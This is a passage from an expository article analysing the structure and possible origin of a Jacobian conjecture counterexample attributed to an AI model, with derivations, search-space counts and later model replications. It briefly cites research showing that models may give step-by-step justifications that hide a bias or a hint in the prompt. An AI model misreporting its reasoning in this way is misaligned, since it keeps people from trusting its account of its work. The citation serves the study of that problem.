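Alpöge's three points all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For this output the cubic is −T³/2 + 2T, which factors as −T(T − 2)(T + 2)/2. Its roots are 0, −2 and 2, and its derivative is 2 − 3T²/2. The formulas above then give the posted points:

| Root T | p′(T) | u | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| −2 | −4 | −1/2 | 1 | −3/2 | 13/2 |
| 2 | −4 | −1/2 | −1 | 3/2 | 13/2 |

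The second and third points differ only in the signs of x and y because their roots are 2 and −2.

The infinite family of collisions described earlier comes from a symmetry that Mboya and colleagues point out. Replacing (x, y, z) by (tx, y/t, z/t²) changes the output from (a, b, c) to (a/t², b/t, tc) and multiplies every root by t. Applying this to the three posted points gives the whole family.

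### An output with no input

For the output (1/3, 2, 2/3), the cubic is

(2/3)T³ − 2T² + 2T − 2/3 = (2/3)(T − 1)³.

Its only root is 1, with multiplicity three. There is no simple root to mark, so F never takes the value (1/3, 2, 2/3). The formula u = 2/p′(T) also shows this, since it would require dividing by zero.

The scaling symmetry turns this one missing output into a curve of missing outputs, (1/(3r²), 2/r, 2r/3) for every nonzero r. F reaches every other point, because a triple root at r forces the coefficients to have these values.

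### Why the determinant is constant

Direct expansion confirms that the determinant is −2 but doesn't show why the nonconstant terms cancel. We can see why from the cubic if we split F into two steps.

The first step sends (x, y, z) to (a, b, T). Since b is y plus 3aT, and a and T are also in the list, replacing b by y does not change the determinant. So it's enough to look at (a, y, T). The derivative of a with respect to z is u³. T = x/(1 + xy) doesn't involve z, and its derivative with respect to x is 1/u². The matrix of derivatives has the rows

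(∗, ∗, u³), (0, 1, 0), (1/u², ∗, 0),

where the starred entries don't matter. Its determinant is −u³ × 1/u² = −u.

The second step sends (a, b, T) to (a, b, c), where the cubic gives c = 2aT³ − bT² + 2T. Since a and b stay the same, the determinant is the derivative of c with respect to T, which is p′(T) = 2/u.

By the chain rule, the determinant of F is the product −u × 2/u = −2. This calculation works only where u is nonzero, but a polynomial that equals −2 wherever u is nonzero must equal −2 everywhere. Mboya and colleagues do a similar calculation with their reciprocal root, where the two factors are −2x and 1/x.

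### Where the inputs go

Every counterexample must lose inputs at infinity, and the cubic shows how this one does. For the outputs (1, 2r + 2/r, 0), the cubic has roots 0, r and 1/r. The root 0 always gives x = 0, and the other two give x = r/(r² − 1) and x = −r/(r² − 1).

At r = 2 the values of x are 2/3 and −2/3. At r = 1.01 the roots are nearly equal, but the values of x are about 50 and −50, and at r = 1.001 they are about 500 and −500. At r = 1 the roots are equal and neither input exists. The output (1, 4, 0) has only the input (0, 4, −63).

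So two roots can meet even though their inputs never do. *Graded Keller maps and the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), an early paper on the map, describes this geometrically. In an ordinary three-to-one covering by roots, sheets would join in some places, but here those places have all moved to infinity.

Mboya and colleagues also connect F to an invertible map. They construct a family of maps, one for each number s, that all have Jacobian determinant −2. When s isn't zero, the map is a counterexample equivalent to F. When s = 0, the map is (z + 4y², y, 2x), which is easy to invert by hand. For nonzero s, a typical output comes from three inputs. As s approaches zero, one of these inputs converges and the other two go to infinity.

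The cubic also explains why Campbell's theorem doesn't rule out F. Given one root, finding the other two requires the square root of the cubic's discriminant, a polynomial in its coefficients that is zero when two roots coincide. *Graded Keller maps and the Jacobian Conjecture* shows that this discriminant isn't the square of any rational formula in a, b and c. The map is therefore not Galois, so the theorem doesn't apply. The classical formula for cubic equations still expresses the inputs in terms of the output, using square roots and cube roots.

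### The surprising step

Much of the explanation applies to any family of polynomials. The map takes a polynomial with one simple root marked to the same polynomial without the mark. A small change in the coefficients moves a simple root only slightly and brings no other root close to it, so the map is one-to-one near every point. It is many-to-one overall because the same polynomial has several roots to mark. This makes it easy to find a map that is locally but not globally invertible.

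The conjecture is about maps from ordinary n-dimensional space, but the set of marked polynomials is usually some other space. For example, a quadratic T² + bT + c with a marked simple root is determined by b and the root T, since these fix c. The root is simple only if 2T + b isn't zero, so the marked quadratics form a plane with a line removed. This is not a copy of the plane, because 2T + b is a nonconstant polynomial with no zeros on it, whereas every nonconstant polynomial on complex n-space has a zero. Cubics that start with T³ have the same problem.

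In Alpöge's cubics, the fixed coefficient is the coefficient of T, so the leading coefficient can vanish and a root can reach infinity. The derivative p′(T) = 2/u is still never zero, but it becomes infinite where u = 0, so it is no longer a polynomial on the space of marked cubics. This removes the objection but does not prove that the space is ordinary three-dimensional space. The formulas above prove that by giving a one-to-one correspondence between triples (x, y, z) and marked cubics.

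### Tao's version

Tao described the same structure on 21 July, starting from multiplication instead of a root. Multiplying a linear expression L = gs + ht by a quadratic expression Q = js² + kst + lt² gives a cubic in s and t. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of the three can serve as L while the other two form Q. So multiplication is three-to-one, apart from the freedom to multiply L by a number and divide Q by it.

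Tao removes that freedom by requiring g²l − ghk + h²j to equal 1. This quantity is the resultant of L and Q, which is zero exactly when they share a root. Setting it to 1 therefore also ensures that they share no root, which is the simple-root condition again. Multiplication is then one-to-one near every pair.

The pairs that satisfy this equation form a four-dimensional space, but it isn't a copy of complex 4-space. Tao therefore keeps only the pairs whose product has s²t-coefficient 1, which means gk + hj = 1. The five numbers g, h, j, k and l now satisfy two equations, so they form a three-dimensional space inside C⁵, the space of five complex numbers.

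This space is C³. If g isn't zero, we can solve the two equations for k and l, so g, h and j determine the point. If g is zero, the equations become h²j = 1 and hj = 1. Their only solution is h = j = 1, although a cubic and a quadratic equation in two unknowns can have as many as six, and k and l are free. So for each value of g, the points with that value form a plane.

The planes also fit together smoothly at g = 0. The coordinates that join them are Alpöge's, with g = x and h = 1 + xy. When g ≠ 0, y = (h − 1)/g, and the formula y = 2hk − gl gives the same value and also works at g = 0. In these coordinates the multiplication map is Alpöge's F, up to constant factors and the order of the outputs. Substituting s = −1 and t = T into 2LQ gives p(T), so the marked root is the root of L. F₃ = x(2 − 3xy − x²z), whose factorization gave a quick proof that F has no polynomial inverse, is twice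 the product of the leading coefficients of L and Q.

Tao also considered other ways to cut the four-dimensional space down to three dimensions. Apart from cuts through the origin, there are only three kinds of cut up to changes of variables, and only the one used here gives C³. Tao called this step a miracle and had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. According to *Coordinate descents, monodromy, and finite normalization of marked-root maps* (2026), a later work identifies the space as ordinary three-dimensional space without choosing coordinates.

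### Tangent lines

David Speyer's note of 23 July found the same cubic in a picture of a plane curve and its tangent lines. Gao sets out the argument in detail. The curve consists of the points (4w − 3w², w² − w³), with one point for each number w. The tangent line at w has the direction (2, w), so its points are

(4w − 3w² + 2γ, w² − w³ + γw),

where γ measures the distance from the point of contact. Eliminating γ shows that the line passes through a given point (X, Y) exactly when

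w³ − 2w² + Xw − 2Y = 0.

This is a cubic in w, so a typical point lies on three tangent lines. For instance, the point (−1, −1) lies on the tangents at w = −1, 1 and 2.

For an output (a, b, c) with c not zero, substituting X = bc, Y = ac² and w = c/T turns the equation into p(T) = 0, so each tangent line through (X, Y) corresponds to a root of Alpöge's cubic. The point (−1, −1) comes from the output (−1, −1, 1), for which the cubic has roots −1, 1 and 1/2.

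An input's x-coordinate is c/γ. If (X, Y) lies on the curve, γ is zero for the tangent at that point. That tangent counts twice in the cubic, and the two inputs that would belong to it are at infinity. The curve has one cusp, or sharp point, at (4/3, 4/27), where all three tangents coincide. All the missing outputs, including (1/3, 2, 2/3), correspond to this cusp.

The map from (γ, w) to the plane has determinant 2γ, so it is not a Keller map. F repairs this by adding x as a third variable, with the output c = γx, and by dividing the other two outputs by c and c². In Gao's account, the added variable contributes a factor γ, and writing w as γu contributes another. Changing from x, y and z to x, xy and x²z contributes x³, and the divisions contribute 1/(γx)³. The product is

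2γ × γ × γ × x³/(γx)³ = 2.

Alpöge lists the outputs in the opposite order, which changes the sign to −2.

The divisions are the delicate part, because they must leave polynomials, and most curves don't allow that.

### More maps of the same kind

Curves of higher degree lead to more counterexamples. On 20 July, the day after Alpöge's post in US time, A. Gallagher published a family of counterexamples in three variables. For every whole number n ≥ 3, the family contains a map for which a typical output has n inputs. In the tangent-line picture, replacing 4w − 3w² by a suitable polynomial of degree d gives d + 1 tangents through a typical point, and so d + 1 inputs. The construction starts at d = 2, since a parabola (d = 1) would give a two-to-one map, which Campbell's theorem rules out.

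Gao works out a case where up to four inputs give the same output, starting from w³ − 6w² + 6w. The three polynomials that define the map have degrees 4, 11 and 12, much higher than those of Alpöge's map. The curve has two cusps and one point where it crosses itself. At the crossing, two different tangents each count twice, so all four inputs are at infinity and the map misses that output. An output of this map can have 4, 3, 2, 1 or no inputs.

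For maps in more variables, Gao replaces the curve with a surface or a higher-dimensional shape, and the tangent lines with a chosen direction at each point. The construction works only if the divisions again leave polynomials, and Gao solves those conditions case by case. This gives two maps in four variables, where a typical output comes from five and ten inputs respectively, and two in five variables, where it comes from six and twelve.

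After a suitable change of coordinates, the five-variable map with six inputs is a four-variable map with an unchanged variable added. Gao proves that the other three maps aren't padded in this way. The proof uses sets of special outputs, such as the outputs that F misses. If a map is padded, every such set is the product of a line and another set. For the four-variable map with ten inputs, Gao finds a separate piece of such a set that is a line with one point removed, which is not a product of that kind.

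According to *Coordinate descents, monodromy, and finite normalization of marked-root maps*, Harish also found marked-root counterexamples in every dimension n from 3 upwards, with n(n − 2) inputs for a typical output, so three for n = 3 and eight for n = 4.

### Who explained it, and with what help

The first explanation seems to have come from X, where a user called davikrehalt posted a geometric account on 20 July, less than ten hours after Alpöge's post, judging by the posts' ID numbers. Tao links to that account and contributed a version that needs little algebraic geometry. Tao disclosed using an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations.

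Gao credits Speyer with isolating the tangent-line mechanism and naming it the "tangent sweep". Speyer's note analyzes Gallagher's family, as its title in van den Essen's reference list shows. Neither Gao nor van den Essen says whether Gallagher or Speyer used AI.

According to Gao's disclosure, the main idea and framework were Gao's, and Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs and the writing. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped with the later review, exact checks and the proofs that some of the maps are not padded.

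AI had a larger share in some of the work on marked cubics. Mboya and colleagues rely on a note that S. Bhalerao sent to the mathematician Adrian Vasiu on 23 July. The note contains the marked-root description, the count of inputs and the proof that the map isn't Galois. They describe it as AI-produced but don't name the model. For their own paper, they directed language-model agents that proposed statements, computations and prose. GPT-6.2 wrote Lean proofs of the algebraic core, and the authors checked the geometric arguments by hand.

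Mboya and colleagues also credit the marked-root description to section 4 of Alpöge's announcement. This looks like a mistake, since the post of 19 July had no sections and gave only the formula, the determinant and the three points. If Alpöge had published such a description, it would be direct evidence that he or the model knew about the cubic before anyone else worked it out.

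## Could the map have been found by search, or did it need an idea?

Blind search would almost certainly have failed, because there are far too many polynomial maps of degree 7. But a few assumptions about the form of the map reduce the problem to equations that a person can solve by hand. So a person or the model needed at least one idea to narrow the search, though perhaps a modest one. Nothing public shows which of the ideas below, if any, Claude Fable 5 used.

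### Why blind search fails

Tao argues, by counting equations and unknowns, that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. If the outputs of a map have degree 7, their derivatives have degree up to 6. Each term of the determinant multiplies three derivatives, so the determinant can have degree 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant must vanish, which gives 1,329 equations. The three outputs have only 120 coefficients each, so there are 360 to adjust.

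The outputs of F actually have degrees 7, 6 and 4. That lowers the count to 679 equations for 239 coefficients, which is still almost three per coefficient.

A system with more equations than unknowns can still have solutions. For example, the map that sends (x, y, z) to (x, y, z + g), where g is any polynomial of degree 7 in x and y, has 36 free coefficients, and its determinant is always 1. It is also obviously invertible. Because there are huge families of such maps, a blind search has a second problem. A program that looked only for constant determinants would mostly find invertible maps, which are of no interest here, so it would also need some way to exclude them.

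Trying every combination of coefficients is infeasible at this size. If each of the 360 coefficients could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷¹ maps. Even a searcher who knew that the answer had exactly 16 terms would have about 10²⁷ ways to choose which terms to include, before assigning their coefficients.

Earlier searchers may also have looked in the wrong place. According to one anonymous recollection online, a postdoc around 2015 was searching through polynomials in about 16 variables, with 80 to 700 terms each and a degree of about 10 in each variable. Alpöge's map has only three variables and 16 terms.

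### What one symmetry does to the count

F has a scaling symmetry, which produced the infinite family of collisions described earlier. Replacing x by x/λ, y by λy and z by λ²z multiplies the three outputs by λ², λ and 1/λ. These are the same three factors in a different order, so they cancel in the determinant and leave it unchanged.

The only terms that don't change under the scaling are products of powers of xy and x²z. Up to degree 14, the highest the determinant of F could have, there are 24 such terms, including the constant. The other 656 terms can't appear in the determinant, so only 23 of the 679 equations remain.

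Now suppose also that z never appears to a higher power than the first. With t = xy, the outputs must have the form

F₁ = zA(t) + y²B(t)

F₂ = yC(t) + xzD(t)

F₃ = xE(t) + x³zG(t)

where A, B, C, D, E and G are polynomials in one variable. In Alpöge's map they have degrees 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0, so a search at these degrees has 16 unknown coefficients. The determinant then has at most 16 terms besides the constant, which gives 16 equations for 16 unknowns.

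Trying values would still be slow, since 16 coefficients between −12 and 12 allow about 2 × 10²² combinations. Solving the equations is much easier. The terms of the determinant that contain z² vanish only if G = 0 or

3AD′ = 2A′D.

If G = 0, every map with a nonzero constant determinant is invertible. If G isn't zero, D isn't either, because D = 0 would make the determinant zero or nonconstant. The equation then implies that D³ is a constant times A², so A and D are constant multiples of w³ and w² for some polynomial w of degree at most 1. If w is constant, the remaining equations have no solution. So w has degree 1, and we can rescale the variables so that w = 1 + t, which explains the (1 + xy)³ and (1 + xy)² in the posted formula.

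The terms with a single z then give linear equations for B, C and E, which leave four numbers free. The terms without z determine those four numbers up to one common factor, and rescaling removes that factor to give F. At these degrees, every other map of this form with a nonzero constant determinant is either invertible or a rescaled copy of F.

Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, look for simple conditions that explain which terms appear in F. The scaling symmetry and linearity in z still allow infinitely many terms, such as x⁴yz and x⁵y²z in F₃. So they add the condition that a highest-degree term in each output is x³z times a power of y, and prove that exactly the 16 terms of F remain. It is hard to see why anyone would impose that condition without having seen F. A searcher could instead have tried low degrees first and raised them gradually. The paper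 leaves the coefficients as an open problem, but the calculation above shows that requiring a constant determinant fixes them up to rescaling.

The symmetry also helps without the assumption about z. *Graded Keller maps and the Jacobian Conjecture* counts 25 coefficients and 27 equations in that case. Rescaling each of the three outputs changes nothing important, so there are really 22 unknowns, and on a naive count there should be no solution. But the equations are still convenient to search, because fixing the coefficients of two outputs makes the equations for the third linear. A program can therefore run through choices for two outputs and use linear algebra to test whether a third exists.

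The same paper proves that every solution is a counterexample unless F₃ is a constant times x, so a searcher who used the symmetry wouldn't need a separate test for invertibility. It also proves that maps with a scaling symmetry can't be counterexamples in two variables, or in any number of variables if all the scaling exponents have the same sign. Someone who tried small exponents in three variables would therefore reach those of F quickly. These theorems came after Alpöge's post, but assuming a symmetry to reduce the number of unknowns is a standard trick that a mathematician or a model could have tried without them.

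### Van den Essen's route

Van den Essen has worked on the conjecture since 1985 and wanted to know how someone could have found the counterexample without AI. In a September 2026 note, he answers this question with elementary algebra, making what he considers the simplest choice at each step.

He starts from the earlier factorization argument that a Keller map is a counterexample if one of its components is a product of two nonconstant polynomials. Not every product can be a component, because the determinant would be zero at any point where all the product's partial derivatives are zero.

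The derivation then goes as follows:

1. **The third output.** The simplest two-variable polynomial with both properties is x + x²y, which equals x(1 + xy). It can't be part of a two-variable counterexample, because its degree is the prime number 3 and Magnus's theorem excludes that. Van den Essen extends it to x + x²y + x³z and takes this as F₃.
2. **The other outputs.** He assumes that F₁ and F₂ are linear in z, so that F₁ = α + βz and F₂ = γ + δz, where α, β, γ and δ are polynomials in x and y.
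3. **The terms with z².** These must vanish, which gives an equation for β and δ. He first looks for solutions of degree at most 1 in x, and finds β = u³ and δ = xu², where u depends only on y. He then notices that the same formulas work for any polynomial u in x and y.
4. **The terms with z.** If x doesn't divide u, these terms force u to be a constant plus a multiple of x. He chooses u = 1 + kxy, with k still unknown.
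5. **The rest of F₁ and F₂.** He tries α = y²p(u) and γ = yq(u), where p and q have degree at most 2. The terms with z show that p has no constant term, and give the three coefficients of q in terms of k and the two coefficients of p. Three unknown numbers remain.
6. **The terms without z.** These form a polynomial of degree at most 6 in u, which must be constant. If p₂ is the coefficient of u² in p, the u⁶ term vanishes only when (p₂ − k)² = 0, so p₂ = k. The u term gives the other coefficient of p as k²/4 + k/2. Finally, the polynomial must have the same value at u = 0 and u = 1, which gives (3k + 2)² = 0 and so k = −2/3.

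That last step uses three conditions to fix three unknowns. Six coefficients of the polynomial in u must vanish, and with these values all six do. The determinant is −1/9, and rescaling the map gives Alpöge's.

Some of these choices look natural only because we know the answer. The clearest example is the third output, x + x²y + x³z, which is Alpöge's F₃ after rescaling. Van den Essen acknowledges that he thought of x + x²y after his former student Stefan Maubach pointed out on the phone that Alpöge's F₃ could not be a component of an invertible map. At first he assumed it was too much to hope that x + x²y itself could be part of a three-variable counterexample, but it can, since replacing y by y − xz in his final map turns the third output into x + x²y.

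This suggests that before July 2026 a specialist could have taken the simplest polynomial with the right properties and asked whether it belongs to a Keller map in three variables. Van den Essen's note gives no sign that he or anyone else had done this.

The choices in steps 4 and 5 also benefit from hindsight. The terms with z leave many possibilities for u, and 1 + kxy is only one of the simplest. The forms y²p(u) and yq(u) are exactly the ones the scaling symmetry requires, but van den Essen never mentions the symmetry. He finds them by asking which solutions look simplest. A searcher who had assumed the symmetry from the start would not have had to guess these forms.

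A derivation written after the fact also leaves out the dead ends. Someone without the answer might have tried F₃ with other terms, outputs quadratic in z, or a different u, and would not have known when to give up on each. But each attempt is quick to test. If there were five choices to make, with four reasonable options for each, there would be about a thousand cases, most of them small systems of equations that a computer algebra program can handle. A patient mathematician could have worked through them, and so could a model with access to such a program.

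### Searches after the fact

At least one person tried searching by computer after the counterexample was known. In the Wolfram community thread *Jacobian conjecture counterexample by LLM*, Antonov describes using FindInstance, a command that looks for values satisfying given conditions, and getting a single result. Antonov then used the Wolfram results to guide a wider, parallel brute-force search in Raku. It's unclear from the posts whether the searches looked for coefficients of a map or for inputs that share an output. Finding more such inputs for a known map is far easier than finding the map, so the thread is little evidence of how hard the original problem was.

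In a mailing-list thread started by van Tol (2026), *On disproving and resurrecting the Jacobian conjecture (1939)*, Brad Klee suspected that the result came from language models being good at combinatorial searching, and asked how large the search space would be. Nobody in the thread gave a figure. Klee asked Claude and dismissed its answer as nonsense.

Whether a search could have found the map depends on how many coefficients are unknown, and that depends almost entirely on what the searcher assumes. If the searcher assumes only the degree, there are 360 unknown coefficients. Also assuming the symmetry and linearity in z reduces the number to 16, and in the last step of van den Essen's derivation there are three.

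### Did the map come from older work?

The best-known suggestion about the map's origin came from Claude, in a chat after the session that produced the map. j2kun quoted this chat on Hacker News, where Claude wrote that the "seed" was "almost certainly" an old rational example by Vitushkin. On 20 July, a member of the mailing list shared what was probably the same chat and described it as Claude's answer to how one could come up with the counterexample.

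That was an informed guess from the finished formula, as a human reader might make, because a new session doesn't normally have access to what the model did in an earlier one. Another commenter quoted a line, apparently from the same chat, in which Claude says it can't remember finding the map. The "almost certainly" therefore deserves little weight. Claude may still have guessed right, and the mathematics somewhat supports a connection.

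Vitushkin produced two relevant examples. The first, from 1971, is a three-sheeted covering, in which a typical point has three points above it. Some of the sheets join along a surface, as the sheets of a cube root join at zero. Once the places where they join are removed, the remaining space can be shrunk continuously to a point, as ordinary space can. So the example topologically resembles a three-to-one counterexample in two complex variables, but Vitushkin did not construct it from polynomials.

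In 1987 Orevkov proved that no counterexample in the plane can be three-to-one. In 1996 he built Vitushkin's covering from analytic functions, but only over a ball. Nguyen Van Chau proved in 1999 that polynomials can't produce this covering.

F shares the number of sheets with the 1971 example, and the general plan of having the sheets join only at places missing from the space of inputs. It differs in having three variables, where Orevkov's theorem does not apply. There is also a three-to-one map of the plane inside F. Because of the scaling symmetry, xy and x²z determine the products F₂F₃ and F₁F₃², and this gives a polynomial map from two variables to two. As *Graded Keller maps and the Jacobian Conjecture* shows, its determinant is

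2(2 − 3xy − x²z)²,

which is not constant, just as Orevkov's theorem requires. The third variable cancels this factor. Someone who knew why three-to-one maps fail in the plane might have thought of adding a variable to repair one, though nobody has reported doing so.

The second example, from 1999, is closer to what the chat suggested. Vitushkin found rational maps of the plane that have constant Jacobian determinant but no inverse. One of them is two-to-one and is undefined along a line. A simple map of this kind, though not necessarily Vitushkin's own formula, sends

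(p, q) to (p², q/p).

This map's Jacobian determinant is 2p × 1/p = 2. The map sends (p, q) and (−p, −q) to the same point, but it is undefined where p = 0 because it divides by p.

F contains this map. Take the inputs for which the second factor of F₃ is zero, so that x²z = 2 − 3xy, and let p = 1/x and q = y/x + 3/(2x²). On these inputs

F₂ = 4q/p and F₁ = (F₂² − 4p²)/16.

Knowing the output is then the same as knowing p² and q/p. The second and third points in Alpöge's post are (p, q) = (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Both give p² = 1 and q/p = 0, so F maps them to the same output. The first point lies on the plane x = 0, where F is one-to-one.

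This close resemblance makes the chat's suggestion more plausible than it first looks, but the resemblance would exist however the map was found. As the previous section explains, the inputs of F correspond to roots of a cubic. When F₃ = 0, one root is always zero, and the other two come from a quadratic and give the two-to-one map.

The step from the older example to F is also large. According to a message in the mailing-list thread that van Tol started, which summarises a German video, the 1999 map had a 1/y term that a third variable might somehow replace. Removing the division is not enough, because no two-to-one polynomial map can be a counterexample, in any number of variables. The new map also needs at least a third input for a typical output. In F the plane x = 0 supplies that input when F₃ = 0, and something has to join the two pieces smoothly without any division, which the two-to-one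 map does not provide. One commenter in the thread with j2kun similarly read Tao as saying that a gap remains between Vitushkin's construction and a counterexample.

### Three routes to the same formula

The three serious possibilities are a restricted search for coefficients, a geometric construction, and the adaptation of a known example. We can compare them by the sort of formula each would be likely to produce.

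A restricted search should be able to find a map like F, which has few terms, low degree in at least one variable, and a simple symmetry. But such a search would usually begin with maps of the form (x + …, y + …, z + …), where the dots stand for terms of higher degree. This is the traditional form for work on the conjecture, and it makes the determinant 1. F is not in this form, since its lowest terms are z, y and 2x, in that order, and its determinant is −2. Rescaling the variables and outputs also can't bring the largest coefficient of F below 12 while keeping all the coefficients whole numbers. A program that tried only single-digit coefficients for these 16 terms would therefore have missed the map, but solving equations for the coefficients would have found it.

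If a map comes from a geometric construction, there should be a good reason why it is three-to-one and why its determinant is constant, and F has a good reason for each. This route also needs little searching. In Tao's version, after choosing to multiply a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, there are only three kinds of slice to test, and one works. A model can reason this way, at least when it already knows the answer. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) reports that Andy Jiang, who posts on X as davikrehalt, used AI to find the first geometric explanation. The paper describes the three cases by how a plane meets a certain curve in space, and proves that the construction works only when the plane touches the curve at a point without following it too closely there.

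The way Alpöge wrote the formula gives slight support to this route. His second output is

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

which is y plus 3x/(1 + xy) times the first output, term by term. That relation is the first step in deriving the cubic. If someone had solved for coefficients as in the 16-term form, it would have been more natural to collect the terms without z as y(1 + 12xy + 9x²y²). The three outputs also come in the order in which they appear in the cubic, from the highest power of T to the lowest. But this is also the order of decreasing degree, and either Alpöge or the model could have tidied the formula after finding it by another method. A version with lowest terms x, y and z exists, but its largest coefficient is 36, so anyone writing a short post might prefer F.

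If F was adapted from Vitushkin's work, it should contain a recognisable older map, and it does. But we would expect the same if F came from the geometric construction, so the older map's presence doesn't distinguish between the two origins.

The finished formula is poor evidence of how the map was found. At the degrees of F, the 16-term form allows only one counterexample up to rescaling, so a coefficient search using that form could only find the same map as a geometric construction, with the same cubic and the same two-to-one piece inside it. Only details of presentation, such as the order of the outputs, could differ.

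A model could also have combined the routes. It might have started from a known two-to-one rational map, tried the corresponding construction with three roots, found the symmetry, and used computer algebra for the coefficients. Or it might have started with the symmetry and low degrees and solved the equations without using the cubic. The counts make a blind search very unlikely, but they don't favour either of these two routes.

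## Have other models found the map again, and what does that show?

Since Alpöge posted his map, at least two people have got a language model to produce it, or essentially the same one. Aaron Lou at OpenAI used a version of Codex that had no web search. A Hacker News user used Claude Fable 5, with hints written by another session of the same model that had the answer.

Both results show that a model can find the map, but they are much weaker evidence about how Claude Fable 5 found it in July. Lou and the Hacker News user already knew that a counterexample existed, and Alpöge's prompt, which would allow a direct comparison, isn't public.

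### Lou's run at OpenAI

Lou ran an internal version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 20 July. It reached essentially the same map as Alpöge's, and Lou published the prompt and a written derivation.

The date matters because the formula had been public for a day at most, too short a time for it to have entered a model's training data. Codex also had no web search, so it had to work from the prompt and what it had learned before the announcement. Prior exposure is harder to rule out for later repetitions.

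The run counts against the suspicion that the AI did little or nothing in the original discovery. If a rival company's model could find the map within a day, it is more plausible that Claude Fable 5 could too. But this is a single success that OpenAI had an obvious reason to publish, so it doesn't give us a success rate. Outsiders can't measure one without access to the same internal version of the model.

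The match between the two maps is only weak evidence that the two models used the same method, since a search for coefficients and a geometric construction can both produce this formula.

A written derivation is better evidence of how a model found the map than the formula alone, but it doesn't necessarily show what the model did. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), which discusses the Jacobian counterexample as an example of an AI result that arrived without its reasoning, warns that a model's explanation may imitate a human explanation instead of reporting the process. It cites Turpin and colleagues, who found that models given prompts biased toward one answer tended to give that answer and justify it step by step without mentioning the bias. A model could likewise write a valid derivation of the map that leaves out a lucky guess, a failed search or a hint from the prompt.

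### Working backwards from the answer

SonOfLilit ran the second repetition to try to make up for the missing chain of thought. The experiment is described in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, posted on Hacker News as a "Show HN", the label users put on their own projects.

SonOfLilit gave one session of Claude Fable 5 the finished map and asked it to write a prompt that would lead to the map without giving it away. A second session, which had not seen the map, tried to follow the prompt. If it succeeded, the first session removed some details from the prompt. If it failed, SonOfLilit told the first session where the second had gone wrong, and the first session changed the prompt to prevent that.

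SonOfLilit summarises the main ideas in the prompt as four pieces of advice:

- Avoid the Bass–Connell–Wright and Drużkowski forms, which lower the degree by adding variables. They feel natural to use here, but they turn a simple example into a complicated one.
- Work in three complex variables, because two are probably not enough.
- Look for a three-to-one map, because a two-to-one map can't work. (SonOfLilit credits this to Euler, but it follows from Campbell's theorem of 1973.)
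- Build the map from two steps, a ratio of polynomials and a shear, whose Jacobian determinants are x and a constant divided by x. Everything that goes wrong should go wrong at x = 0, which is where the expression 1 + xy comes from.

A well-read specialist could have given the first three pieces of advice before July 2026. Monash Lens suggests that the difficulty lay in finding a good way to search an enormous space of possible maps. These three pieces of advice narrow that search considerably but leave the construction open.

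The fourth is much closer to the answer. We can see how close by trying to finish the construction from it. Here is one way, though the model may have done it differently.

Take the ratio s = (1 + xy)/x. Let the second step keep two outputs, b and c, and replace s by a third:

a = (bs − 2s² + cs³)/2

This is a cubic in s because we want three inputs for a typical output. The determinant of this step is the derivative of a with respect to s, which is (b − 4s + 3cs²)/2. We want it to be 1/x, and this fixes b:

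b = 2/x + 4s − 3cs²

Putting this into the formula for a, and replacing s by (1 + xy)/x, gives

a = (1 + xy) × [x(2 + xy) − c(1 + xy)²] / x³.

The only thing left to choose is c. For a to be a polynomial, x³ must divide the square bracket. Comparing the terms with low powers of x shows that this happens only if

c = 2x − 3x²y + x³ × (any polynomial).

The simplest way to bring in the third variable is to let that last polynomial be −z. Then a, b and c are Alpöge's F₁, F₂ and F₃. The divisions in b also cancel, which they would not if the coefficient −2 in the cubic were any other number. The first step, from (x, y, z) to (s, b, c), has determinant −2x, and multiplying this by 1/x gives the required determinant, −2.

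So given the fourth piece of advice and the expression 1 + xy, the rest of the derivation is about half a page of algebra. A model still has to make some choices, such as the exact ratio and the form of the cubic, and could get any of them wrong. But the idea of splitting the determinant into x and 1/x is most of the discovery, and it came from a session that already had the answer. Van den Essen had similar help in his derivation without AI, since he took his third output from the known map.

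### How much help did the second session need?

SonOfLilit's post links to one successful conversation and to a longer prompt that SonOfLilit describes as tested and containing everything needed. Another user called that prompt "extremely dense". SonOfLilit doesn't say how many runs there were, how many failed or how often the final prompt works.

SonOfLilit thought the four-point summary was probably too short for Claude Fable 5 to succeed consistently without a good harness (the software that gives a model tools and keeps it working). But SonOfLilit also believed the full prompt could be simplified further, and had stopped only because it was time to sleep. The experiment therefore shows an amount of help that was enough at least once, though the minimum could be much lower.

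The procedure also makes the prompt hard to interpret. Each time a run failed, the first session, which had the answer, added advice to prevent the same mistake. After a few rounds, a prompt can contain a lot of information about the map even if it never states the formula. SonOfLilit, who is not a mathematician, followed the runs well enough to guess when the model was getting sidetracked, but may not have been able to judge how much each change revealed about the map.

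Despite its title, the experiment didn't reveal the model's chain of thought either. Anthropic hides it, so the linked conversation contains only the model's replies.

SonOfLilit offers the result as a source of intuition, and it is useful for that because it shows how a short list of ideas can lead to such a map. But the prompt is a poor guide to what Alpöge might have written, because he couldn't have based his advice on the finished map unless he or the model had already found it.

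### Knowing that the conjecture is false

After 19 July, a prompt asking for a counterexample would hint that one exists, even if it gave no mathematical advice. Before then, anyone working on the conjecture had to decide how to divide their effort between proving and disproving it, and a search for a counterexample could go on indefinitely without showing whether one existed. Afterwards, a model could treat each failed attempt as a reason to try another form rather than as evidence that the conjecture was true.

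Alpöge's post also revealed that a counterexample exists in three variables, has degree only 7 and fits in a short message. Someone who had read the post would know to keep the search small, while an earlier searcher might reasonably have tried more variables or higher degrees. A person who knows this can easily pass it on to a model by accident, for example by asking for a "simple" or "explicit" counterexample.

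Events soon after the announcement show how such a hint can work. The Gaussian moments conjecture concerns the averages of powers of a polynomial in normally distributed random variables. It was known to imply the Jacobian conjecture, so the Jacobian counterexample meant that it was false too. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) describes how ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro was told about the disproof and asked whether a small counterexample to the second conjecture might therefore exist. The model produced one in four variables without further human intervention. After seeing it, Claude Fable 5 found one in three variables.

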